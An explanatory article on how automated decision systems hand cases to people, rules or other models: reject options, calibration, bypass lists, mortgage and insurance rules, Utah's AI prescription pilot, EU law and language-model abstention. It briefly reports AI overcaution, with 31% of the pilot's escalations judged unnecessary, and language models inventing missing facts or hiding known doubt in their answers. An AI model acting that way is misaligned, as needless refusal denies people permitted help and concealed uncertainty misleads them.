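# Fallback routes in automated decisions: handing cases to rules or people when a model should not decide

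## What a fallback route is and what it is made of

Banks, hospitals, public agencies and websites use statistical models to make large numbers of routine decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or which patient a doctor should see first. A trained model normally returns an answer for any input, even when that answer is little better than a guess. A fallback route is the path a case takes when the model is not allowed to decide it or cannot. The case might go to a caseworker, a fixed rule or another model, or back to the applicant with a request for a clearer document.

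The idea began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied characters corrupted by poor printing or device noise and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow formalised the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for the same practice and asked how low an error rate a classifier can reach while answering a given share of cases.

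### The four parts

A working route has a signal, a router, a destination and a record. The signal is a measurement or message, such as a low confidence score, that marks a case as one the model should not decide. The router is the logic that reads the signal and sends the case to its destination, which is the person, rule or system that takes it over. The record shows which cases left the model, why, where they went and who settled them.

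Research on the subject has mostly concerned the signal and the router. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which identifies inputs where the predictor is likely to be wrong. For an input x, the combined model returns either the prediction h(x) or the empty symbol ∅. Mathematically, ∅ is a complete output, but when an office uses such a model to decide claims, a claimant whose case returns ∅ is still waiting for an answer.

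*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) shows that the empty symbol leaves out how well a rejected case is handled afterwards. "Learning to reject" methods penalise each rejection but do not model this either. "Learning to defer" methods do, by minimising the sum of the model's expected loss on the cases it keeps, the expert's expected loss on the cases passed on, and a fixed penalty for each handoff. A router that does not account for the expert's error rate can pass on cases that the expert gets wrong as often as the model does, and the organisation then pays for handoffs that bring no benefit.

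All four parts appear in the programming interface for Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several Claude models include safety classifiers that can decline a request. The signal is a field in the response with the value "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The router is a setting in the request. By default, the system uses the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, if there is one, but a programmer can instead name up to three models for the system to try in order. The destination is the fallback model, and the record is a list in the response with an entry for every attempt. Anyone who scores these models needs that list to avoid attributing the fallback model's answers to the original model. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the testing tool of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also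 records which model produced each answer.

Such a route can also fail without anyone noticing. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic's system skips the second attempt and returns the refusal. It returns the refusal as a normal, successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors misses it. Anthropic advises programmers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and to set an alarm on the gap between the two counts. An office can do the same with paper files by counting the cases that leave the model and the cases that someone settles, then looking for the rest.

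### Why a model gives no decision

People say "the model declined" when at least four things may have happened: the evidence was weak, the case was out of scope, the model refused on policy grounds, or there was a technical failure. The remedies differ, so a router that treats them alike will send many cases to the wrong place.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses the example of a system that names bird species to distinguish weak evidence from out-of-scope inputs. A blurred photograph of a bird gives the system too little information, while a photograph of an apple is outside its domain, however sharp it is.

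Hendrickx and colleagues give the matching technical terms. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between the recorded features and the answer. Sometimes this is because two cases with different true answers look the same on file, as when two claimants report identical income and rent but one has a lodger the form does not ask about. It can also happen because the chosen type of model is too simple for the pattern. More training examples of the same kind fix neither problem, though adding the missing information may fix the first. Novelty rejection covers cases unlike anything in the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. The two usually need different checks. A filter in front of the model can catch novelty by comparing a new case with the training data, but a check for ambiguity normally needs the model's output.

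However, distance from the training data is only a rough guide to whether a case is within the model's scope. A claim can have ordinary figures but fall under a scheme for which nobody approved the model.

A refusal on policy grounds does not depend on the strength of the evidence. A language model, or its provider's filter, declines because the request falls into a restricted category, and better documents would not change that. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of language models, uses "abstention" for policy refusals and other non-answers alike, but distinguishes whether a question has an answer, whether the model has enough confidence in its response, and whether the question and response accord with human values. For routing, "abstain" is more useful in a narrower sense, meaning that the model, or a check around it, gives no decision on a case. It is also useful to attach the reason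 and keep "refusal" for policy. A refusal does not prove that the request was improper, since Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger its "cyber" category.

Technical failure is the simplest of the four. A server is down, a file will not open, or too many requests have arrived at once. The usual remedy is to try again or switch to a backup. Anthropic's system handles these failures separately from refusals. It returns rate-limit, overload and server errors to the caller unchanged and does not start the fallback. Some technical failures can look like unusual inputs, however. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors among the causes of outlying inputs, so a faulty scanner in a post room may send the router a sudden run of strange claims.

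Language models can be harder to build a fallback around, because the signal to fall back may be only a sentence in the model's output. Anthropic distinguishes three cases: refusals by a classifier carry a special field, failed input checks produce an error code, and refusals written by the model itself arrive as standard text. A program can branch on a field or a code, but it has to interpret text. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of language models on unanswerable questions, uses another language model to interpret the answers. Under its instructions, "I don't know" counts as abstention, and so does an answer that points out the fault in the question, but a direct answer without sufficient caveats does not.

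### Where cases go, and how long they can wait

Five kinds of destination cover most routes:

- A person. A postal worker reads the handwritten address that defeated the sorting machine.
- A fixed rule. A web shop that knows nothing about a new visitor shows its most popular items, a default that Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, also mentions.
- A second model. A chat user's blocked request runs again on a less capable model, with a notice of the switch, as in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Traffic also flows the other way: a small, cheap model can keep the easy inputs and pass the hard ones to a larger one.
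- A request for more evidence. A banking app asks the customer to photograph a cheque again in better light.
- A safe state, meaning a condition the system can hold without further decisions and with acceptable risk. A robot vacuum cleaner that has lost its position stops its brushes and stands still.

Some cases have no fallback destination. For example, when a prompt tries to extract Claude's internal reasoning, Anthropic blocks it and doesn't pass it to another model. This can be a sound choice if it is deliberate and the user learns what happened.

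The destinations available to a case depend largely on what happens while it waits for a decision. A loan application can wait overnight with little harm, so the router can choose the best-qualified destination and let the case queue. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second. If a person needs ten seconds to look up, understand the road and take the wheel, the car travels about 280 metres under the control of a system that has just abstained. The router therefore needs a destination that works immediately and without help, such as a controlled stop off the road. A person can take over only afterwards or with enough warning.

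Most cases lie in between. A benefits claim can wait a day without much harm, but after a month the claimant may lose their home. The useful comparison is between how long a case can wait before the delay does harm and how long the destination takes to handle it on its busiest day, including time in the queue.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, and a model can decide each one. The office knows from past claims that staff checked by hand that the model's error rate varies by type of claim, so it has sorted the claims into four bands by error rate.

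| Band | Claims a day | Model's error rate | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| B | 150 | 7% | 10.5 |
| C | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| D | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.45% | 44.5 |

A wrong decision costs the office 400 units, and a human review costs 20. If the model decides every claim, it makes 44.5 errors a day, which cost 17,800 units. A third of those errors come from band D, which contains a twentieth of the claims.

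Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener define both with a selection function g(x), which in the simplest version is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g, and selective risk is the average of loss times g, divided by coverage. If the loss is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, selective risk is the number of errors on accepted cases divided by the number of accepted cases. Suppose the office sends bands C and D to caseworkers, and the model decides the other 850 claims with 17.5 errors. Coverage is then 85%, and selective risk is 17.5/850, or about 2.1%.

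| Bands sent away | Coverage | Errors by the model | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44.5 | 4.45% |
| D | 95% | 29.5 | 3.1% |
| C and D | 85% | 17.5 | 2.1% |
| B, C and D | 70% | 7 | 1.0% |

Plotting the percentages against each other gives a risk-coverage curve, the standard picture of what a model gains by abstaining. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes one family of methods that fixes the coverage and minimises the risk, and another that fixes the risk and maximises the coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) takes a target risk and uses a sample of labelled cases to build a selection function that should meet the target with high probability. The method needs a sample because the true coverage and risk depend on a distribution of cases that nobody observes directly, so the office's percentages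 would also be estimates.

Anyone considering a target of zero errors should first check what share of cases the model would still decide. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this target under favourable assumptions: the labels contain no noise, and one of the candidate rules is perfect. If the number of candidate rules is finite, a classifier can guarantee zero errors by answering only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer, and with enough data it still answers most cases. With infinitely many candidates, that coverage is not guaranteed in general, and for some distributions the classifier must reject every case. The benefits office is in a similar position because its model makes errors in all four bands, so it could reach zero errors only by letting the model decide no cases.

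Selective risk also excludes errors made at the destination. If the caseworkers decide 10% of their 150 claims wrongly, they add 15 errors to the model's 17.5, for a total of 32.5 in 1,000 claims. That is still fewer than 44.5, but the office's error rate is 3.25%, higher than the 2.1% a manager might assume from the model's dashboard alone.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of the 100 claims in band C a confidence of 88% and gets 88 of them right, it is calibrated on that band. If it gives each a confidence of 97% and still gets 88 right, it is overconfident, and a router that sends away everything below 95% will keep all 100 claims, including the 12 errors. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) plots calibration, instead of error, against coverage.

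A score is useful for routing only if it is lower for riskier cases, which calibration alone does not ensure. A model that states 95.55% confidence on all 1,000 claims and is right on 95.55% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the router cannot use its score to tell band A from band D. In a preprint from the company Haske Labs, Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted cases if and only if no band of lower scores is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. Suppose the office's model gave its highest scores to band D, followed by A, B and C. Sending away C would cut selective risk to 3.6%, and sending away B as well would cut it to 2.9%. Sending away A too would leave the model deciding only the 50 claims in band D and getting 30% of them wrong.

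## Deciding in advance which cases the model may not settle

Before setting a confidence threshold, the organisation should write a list of cases that bypass the model whatever its confidence score. The score is at best an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. It doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do or show whether the law entitles the person to a human decision. It can also be high for a case outside the model's scope.

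The hypothetical benefits office might start with one entry for each of the four main grounds.

| Ground | Entry on the list | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the tested scope | The claim falls under a scheme that began after the model's last test | A caseworker trained on that scheme |
| Severe or irreversible consequences | The decision could stop a household's only income | A senior caseworker |
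| Legal right to human involvement | The claimant asks for a person | A caseworker with authority to change the decision |
| Direction of the decision | The model would reject the claim | Any caseworker |

A program can check most of these entries against fields in the file before the model runs. Only the entry on direction needs the model's output. An entry such as "complex cases" is much weaker because it doesn't specify which cases are complex, and in practice that decision is often left to the model. Automatic detection of unusual inputs can supplement the list but not replace it.

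The case for listing severe decisions is partly arithmetic. Suppose that wrongly stopping a household's only income costs 20,000 units, instead of the usual 400, and that a review still costs 20. If reviewers catch the model's errors, review is worthwhile whenever the model is wrong more than once in 1,000 cases. To be reasonably sure of a lower error rate, the office would need about 3,000 hand-checked decisions with no errors, since the upper 95% confidence limit after n error-free cases is roughly 3/n. At five such decisions a day, that takes 600 working days. Until then, the office has no good evidence that the model can decide these cases alone, whatever its scores. The case is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because an appeal can restore a payment but may not recover a lost home.

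### Two kinds of referral in mortgage lending

Fannie Mae, a US company that buys home loans from lenders, has a long-established system with a separate output for cases outside its scope. Lenders submit applications to Desktop Underwriter, which returns one of four recommendations listed in Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. Approve/Ineligible means the credit risk is acceptable but the loan fails some other Fannie Mae requirement.

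"Out of Scope" means that DU cannot assess that kind of loan or borrower, so it is not a finding about risk. A lender that wants to go ahead has to underwrite the loan manually. This takes longer, according to *Out of Scope Recommendations*, a commercial guide for home buyers.

"Refer with Caution" means that DU has assessed the application and found a combination of risk factors that Fannie Mae does not accept for loans approved through DU. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* (2019), if the data were accurate, the lender cannot deliver the loan as a DU loan. According to a companion guide for buyers, *Refer with Caution Recommendations*, the lender can correct any errors in the data and resubmit, have a human underwriter assess the loan under Fannie Mae's manual guidelines, or decline the application.

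Keeping the two outputs separate helps the underwriter who takes over. An "Out of Scope" file comes with no assessment from the model, while with a "Refer with Caution" file the underwriter knows that the recorded data point to high risk and can begin by checking them. The manual guidelines also give the underwriter a standard to apply.

DU leaves the final refusal to the lender, but the lender can decline a borrower after a "Refer with Caution" without doing a manual review. Manual reviews cost money, so some lenders may well treat the referral as a rejection. An organisation that wants a referral to lead to a real second look has to require one and count how often it happens.

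### Letting the model approve but not deny

Health insurance has produced the clearest rules that treat approvals and denials differently. Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. A wrongful denial can leave a patient without care, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money.

California's SB 1120, a 2024 law, covers this kind of review by health plans and disability insurers. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), explains that a decision support tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the decision must also draw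 on the patient's own medical information, not solely on a group dataset.

Such a law, which people often call "approve-only", may also restrict automatic approvals. Its ban on denying, delaying and modifying does not cover approval, but its rule on who determines medical necessity is not limited to denials. An insurer that approves requests automatically may therefore need to show that an approval is not itself a determination of medical necessity. The ban on delay also creates a problem for an insurer whose software approves easy requests within seconds but leaves the rest in a queue with too few clinicians, even if no program has denied anything.

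The US government is testing a similar rule in Medicare, its health insurance for older and some disabled people. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in 2026 and is due to run until 2031, technology companies use AI to help review prior authorisation requests for selected services. The review ends in a provisional "affirmation" or "non-affirmation" of coverage, according to the Federal Register notice *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). A provider can skip the request, but the claim then faces medical review before payment, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

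A licensed clinician must review every non-affirmation, according to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*. But the companies have a financial reason to want non-affirmations, because CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from their reviews, according to the National Law Review. Their clinicians could sign off on a large number of denials. CMS has tried to offset this incentive. It audits decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria, cuts payments for inaccurate ones and can expel companies with a high rate of inaccuracy, according to a summary published by Warren County, New Jersey. The companies must also pay for unlimited resubmissions. These measures probably matter at least as much as the clinician's signature, since they make wrongful denials expensive. The American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process*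 (2025) still warns of unintended consequences.

Suppose the benefits office's model would approve 800 of the day's 1,000 claims and reject 200, and that 20 of its 44.5 errors are wrongful approvals and 24.5 are wrongful rejections. An approve-only rule would send all 200 rejections to caseworkers, at a cost of 4,000 units. If each error costs 400 units, the rule recovers this cost when the caseworkers correct at least 10 wrongful rejections, net of any new mistakes they make. The rule doesn't catch the 20 wrongful approvals, which need a separate check.

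Whether approving is safer than refusing also depends on the decision. A wrong approval in insurance usually wastes money, but in prescribing it can give a patient the wrong drug, so a model that is allowed to approve but not refuse still needs tight limits on what it can approve.

### A narrow scope: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI system. Its 2026 pilot with Doctronic lets software renew prescriptions. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an attached list. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, which US law restricts because of the risk of abuse.

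That task is narrow, but it covers a broad list of drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 drugs, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by JAMA Health Forum, reports 192. The list includes vitamins, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs.

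A patient first proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system reads the photograph and checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for more recent information. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the patient answers questions about their condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and the system applies clinical guidelines. It must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, raise a safety concern, fall outside the guidelines or suggest the case is too clinically complex. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal back to one.

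The agreement leaves a gap at the first step. If the system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, it tells the patient it cannot help and gives them an email address for technical support. Someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets needs a route to a clinician at that point, even though the failure is technical.

The triggers for complexity are also vague. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without giving their values, and it names benchmarks for agreement with physicians without setting targets. In a later pilot with another company, Legion, the state set more specific conditions that an outside reviewer can test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's system must escalate if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. It also needs more than 98% agreement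 with physicians on its first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, before it moves to random sampling.

Doctronic's pilot relaxes human review in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which is weaker than the agreement.)

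The results for the first five months all come from the first stage. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The other 28% went to physicians, who judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, about 65 were renewals that the reviewing physician accepted, 7 were renewals on which the physician wanted more information, 19 were justified escalations and 9 were unnecessary ones. The state was content with the unnecessary escalations for now, and TechTarget quotes its view that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

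The higher figure of 97% should be read with caution because it counts a recommendation as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one accepted it. Both figures are below the 98% that Legion must reach, although the two pilots may not measure agreement in the same way. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, but the state has begun an independent review.

The physicians also judged each case on information the system had gathered, so they could have missed anything important it failed to ask about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses the related question of whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record.

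The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, records no reports of serious incidents and no robust evidence yet of benefits. Outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office replied that "hard stops" prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The testers' findings are a good reason to enforce the list of excluded cases outside the model where possible, because users can't persuade a fixed check to make a mistake, as they might a language model.

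Someone also needs to control changes to the list. Doctronic hopes to add drugs once the system has proved safe. Under the agreement, changes to the company's proposal need written approval from the office's director, in consultation with the state's licensing division. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah later removed two drugs from the list.

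### What European law requires

In the European Union, some entries on the list come from the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A lender relying on either exception can therefore automate loan decisions, but it still needs a working route to a person.

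Article 22 can still apply when an employee makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in credit, public benefits and education. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong), override an output and stop the system safely. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people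 must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one way to achieve robustness, so the Act does not require every high-risk system to have one. Neither article lists cases that must bypass the model.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

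### Whether mandatory oversight protects people

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence often contradicts. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. When something goes wrong, a caseworker who had little real control can take the blame instead of the officials who chose the system and the company that built it.

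This is a serious objection to a bypass list that sends every listed case to a person. If that person has two minutes for each file and follows the model anyway, the list does little more than shift the blame to them.

One reply is that the law can require evidence that oversight works, as Green's own proposal does. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present this evidence for its planned oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and approve or reject the system. The agency could gather some of the evidence by giving the model's reviewers cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong, and counting how many of the model's errors they correct.

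Agreement rates alone cannot show whether physicians review cases carefully. A physician who approves every renewal without reading it would agree with the model 100% of the time, as would a careful physician checking a perfect model. The disagreements in Utah are mildly reassuring because they show that the reviewers did not simply accept everything. WISeR's audits provide better evidence in principle, because CMS compares the final decisions with its coverage rules.

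Even good evidence about reviewers would not settle whether the agency should use the model or who should have a say in that choice. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a fair answer about the first stage, but it could not justify the later stages, in which most renewals would go out without a physician's review. Before Utah approved a pilot for acne prescriptions later that year, the company met the board, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews.

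## Getting a signal that the model should not decide

A bypass list removes whole groups of cases before the model runs. The system needs to check the remaining cases one by one, and it can do so when the input arrives, when the model produces a score or an answer, and whenever the person affected asks for a human. Early checks usually cost the least to run. Testing whether a field is empty costs almost nothing, while having a second language model read the first one's answer can double the cost of a decision.

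### Checks on the input

The simplest checks look for missing or impossible values. At the benefits office, a claimant might leave the rent field blank. If the software turns the blank into a zero, a person who pays 900 a month looks like someone who lives rent-free, and the model may reject the claim with high confidence. The check has to run on the form as the claimant submitted it, before the software fills in any blanks. Making the field compulsory is a poor substitute, because people who have no answer will type something to get past it. A "does not apply" option works better. The check will still miss plausible mistakes, such as a rent of 90 when the claimant meant 900.

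Systems that read images need a different check, one on the quality of the image. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and some software screens photographs of the retina for this damage without a doctor reading each one. The software needs to check that the photograph is in focus, is bright enough and shows the right part of the retina. If the photograph fails, the operator can take another while the patient is still in the chair, which is far easier than calling them back. If repeated attempts fail, an eye specialist needs to examine the patient.

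The people who build the gate should set it by the model's error rate at each level of image quality, because the model may still misclassify a photograph that looks acceptable to a person. A stricter gate prevents more errors but leaves more patients without a result. Even a strict gate will let through a sharp photograph of an eye with some other disease, and software that checks only for diabetic damage may correctly find none and miss a tumour.

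The simplest test for unfamiliar inputs checks whether each field falls within the range seen in training. It misses strange combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a retirement pension, because both the age and the pension are ordinary on their own. A test that measures how far a new claim is from the most similar past claims can catch these, but someone has to decide how to weigh a difference in age against a difference in income.

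These tests also produce false alarms. Suppose five of the office's 1,000 daily claims are unlike the training data, and the office sets the test to flag 1% of ordinary claims. If the test catches four of the five, caseworkers receive about 14 flagged claims a day, of which ten are ordinary. Reviewing all 14 costs 280 units and a wrong decision costs 400, so the test lowers total cost if the caseworkers correct at least one error a day that the model would have made.

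Comparing new inputs with old ones will not reveal that the rules have changed. If the government raised the income limit last month, this month's claims look like last year's, but some of the right answers are different. The affected claims belong on the bypass list until someone has updated and retested the model.

### The model's own confidence

Most classification models produce a probability for each possible answer, so this signal takes almost no extra work to get. It is most useful for borderline cases that resemble the training data and can fail badly on cases that are very different from that data.

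Suppose a simplified version of the office's model uses only monthly income. It computes a score z = (1,500 − income)/250 and converts it into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^−z). All the incomes in its training data were below 4,000.

| Income on the form | Score z | Probability of approval | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 88% | Approve, with 88% confidence |
| 1,500 | 0 | 50% | Neither |
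| 2,000 | −2 | 12% | Reject, with 88% confidence |
| 12,000 | −42 | Almost 0% | Reject, with over 99.99% confidence |

The last claimant earns 1,000 a month but entered a yearly income by mistake. With the correct income, the model would have approved the claim with 88% confidence. Instead it wrongly rejects the claim, with more confidence than it had in almost any decision on the training data. The score grows with distance from the 1,500 boundary, and the formula turns a large score into near-certainty even if the model has never seen a similar case. A confidence threshold would let this rejection through, but a range check would stop it.

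Recalibration corrects a model's confidence using labelled cases held out from training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number. In band C, the overconfident model gave its answers 97% confidence but got only 88% right. A confidence of 97% corresponds to a score of about 3.48, and 88% to about 1.99, so dividing the scores by 1.75 brings the stated confidence into line with the results.

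This would not help the claimant with the yearly income. The correction comes from ordinary claims, so dividing −42 by 1.75 still gives −24, which is over 99.99% confidence. When there are only two possible answers, dividing the scores also leaves cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't repair a model that gives its highest scores to its riskiest claims.

Recalibration also needs enough labelled cases. If the model gets 88 out of 100 claims right, its true accuracy could easily be six points higher or lower. The office also has to recalibrate again when the model or the mix of claimants changes.

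Another approach is to train several models on different samples of the data and look for disagreement. Suppose five models give an unusual claim approval probabilities of 95%, 90%, 60%, 35% and 20%. An office that ran only the first model would see a confident approval and miss the disagreement that is a reason to call a caseworker. But models trained on similar data often share the same mistake. All five would probably have learned that higher incomes lead to rejection, so they would agree on the yearly-income claim. Running five models also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

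### How a language model's non-answer reaches the program

Suppose the benefits office also uses a language model to read employers' letters and report whether a claimant's job has ended. The program that receives its output has to distinguish a decision from at least four kinds of non-answer.

| What happened | What the program receives | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports too little evidence | "I don't know" in some form of words, or a fixed option | Exact match if the option is fixed; otherwise a second model or a person reads the text |
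| The model declines on policy grounds | Usually ordinary text | A separate refusal field, if the interface has one; otherwise someone or something has to interpret the text |
| The provider's filter blocks the request | A special code, with empty, partial or substitute text | Read the code before the text |
| The model evades the question | Fluent text about the letter, but no decision | Accept only a fixed list of answers |

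The special code is often a stop reason, a value that records why the output ended, such as Anthropic's "refusal". A stop reason can also show that an answer hit its length limit before reaching the conclusion. Providers use different names for these codes and can change them, so programmers should follow the current documentation and test the fallback route with each new version.

Misreading a refusal as an answer can be worse than losing it. Suppose the program asks the model whether the letter shows that the job has ended, then searches the reply for "yes" or "no". If the model replies "I cannot help with this request", a search that matches parts of words will find "no" inside "cannot". The program would then record that the job has not ended, and the office might reject the claim.

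Similarly, a program that asks for a list of dangerous drug interactions may treat a blank response as a finding that there are none. These mistakes all skew results in the same direction, and nothing in the record shows that the model never assessed the case.

A safer program accepts only a short list of exact values, such as "ended", "not ended" and "insufficient evidence". It passes on the first two as answers. It sends "insufficient evidence" to a caseworker, along with any reply not on the list, such as a blank or an evasive reply like "The claimant's employment status depends on several factors". Without the "insufficient evidence" option, the program pushes the model to guess when the letter doesn't settle the question.

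If a program relies on an automatic switch to a fallback model, such as Anthropic's, it should check which model answered. An office that set its confidence threshold by testing the first model doesn't know the second model's error rate at that threshold. The program should either apply a threshold tested on the model that answered or send the case to a caseworker.

Refusal rates can also change sharply from one model to another. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of code that names non-existent software packages, recorded refusals from five models on one coding task. The rate was 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures depend on the study's definition of a refusal, and rates for benefits letters may differ. Still, they are a good reason to measure refusals again before replacing a model, even with another from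 the same provider. With 1,000 letters a day, caseworkers would receive about 13 at the lowest of these rates and about 315 at the highest.

### How well models recognise questions they cannot answer

Fixed options work only if the model chooses "insufficient evidence" at the right times. *AbstentionBench* tested this with 20 language models, 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer or rested on a false assumption. Others lacked an essential fact, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much medicine to give it and the prescription is in milligrams per kilogram.

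The researchers created some of the questions by deleting the context from ordinary maths, science and medical problems, leaving only the question. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions about unknowable facts but close to zero on medical questions with all information about the patient removed. Model size made almost no difference to average recall across versions of Llama with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

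Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they were built from. Letting one of the reasoning models think for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes reduced it. When a question lacked necessary facts, the models often invented them.

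The models' written reasoning contained more signs of doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution without stating it in the answer. A router could check the reasoning for doubt, if the provider makes it available, but this would raise more false alarms. When *AbstentionBench* included the reasoning in its measurements, a smaller share of the abstentions it counted was appropriate.

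A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every question, was an easier improvement. When it described when to abstain, models abstained more often without a significant rise in inappropriate abstentions. An office can try this in an afternoon, though the researchers doubted that it solved the underlying problem.

The language model that judged the benchmark's answers agreed with human labels 88% of the time and detected 83% of true abstentions. That is tolerable for comparing models, but an office that used this judge to route cases would record about 17 of every 100 abstentions as decisions. A fixed option for abstaining avoids most of this problem. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to write "I don't know" in one exact form, so software could find it without a judge.

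### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these failures in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns a model's initial training on large amounts of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

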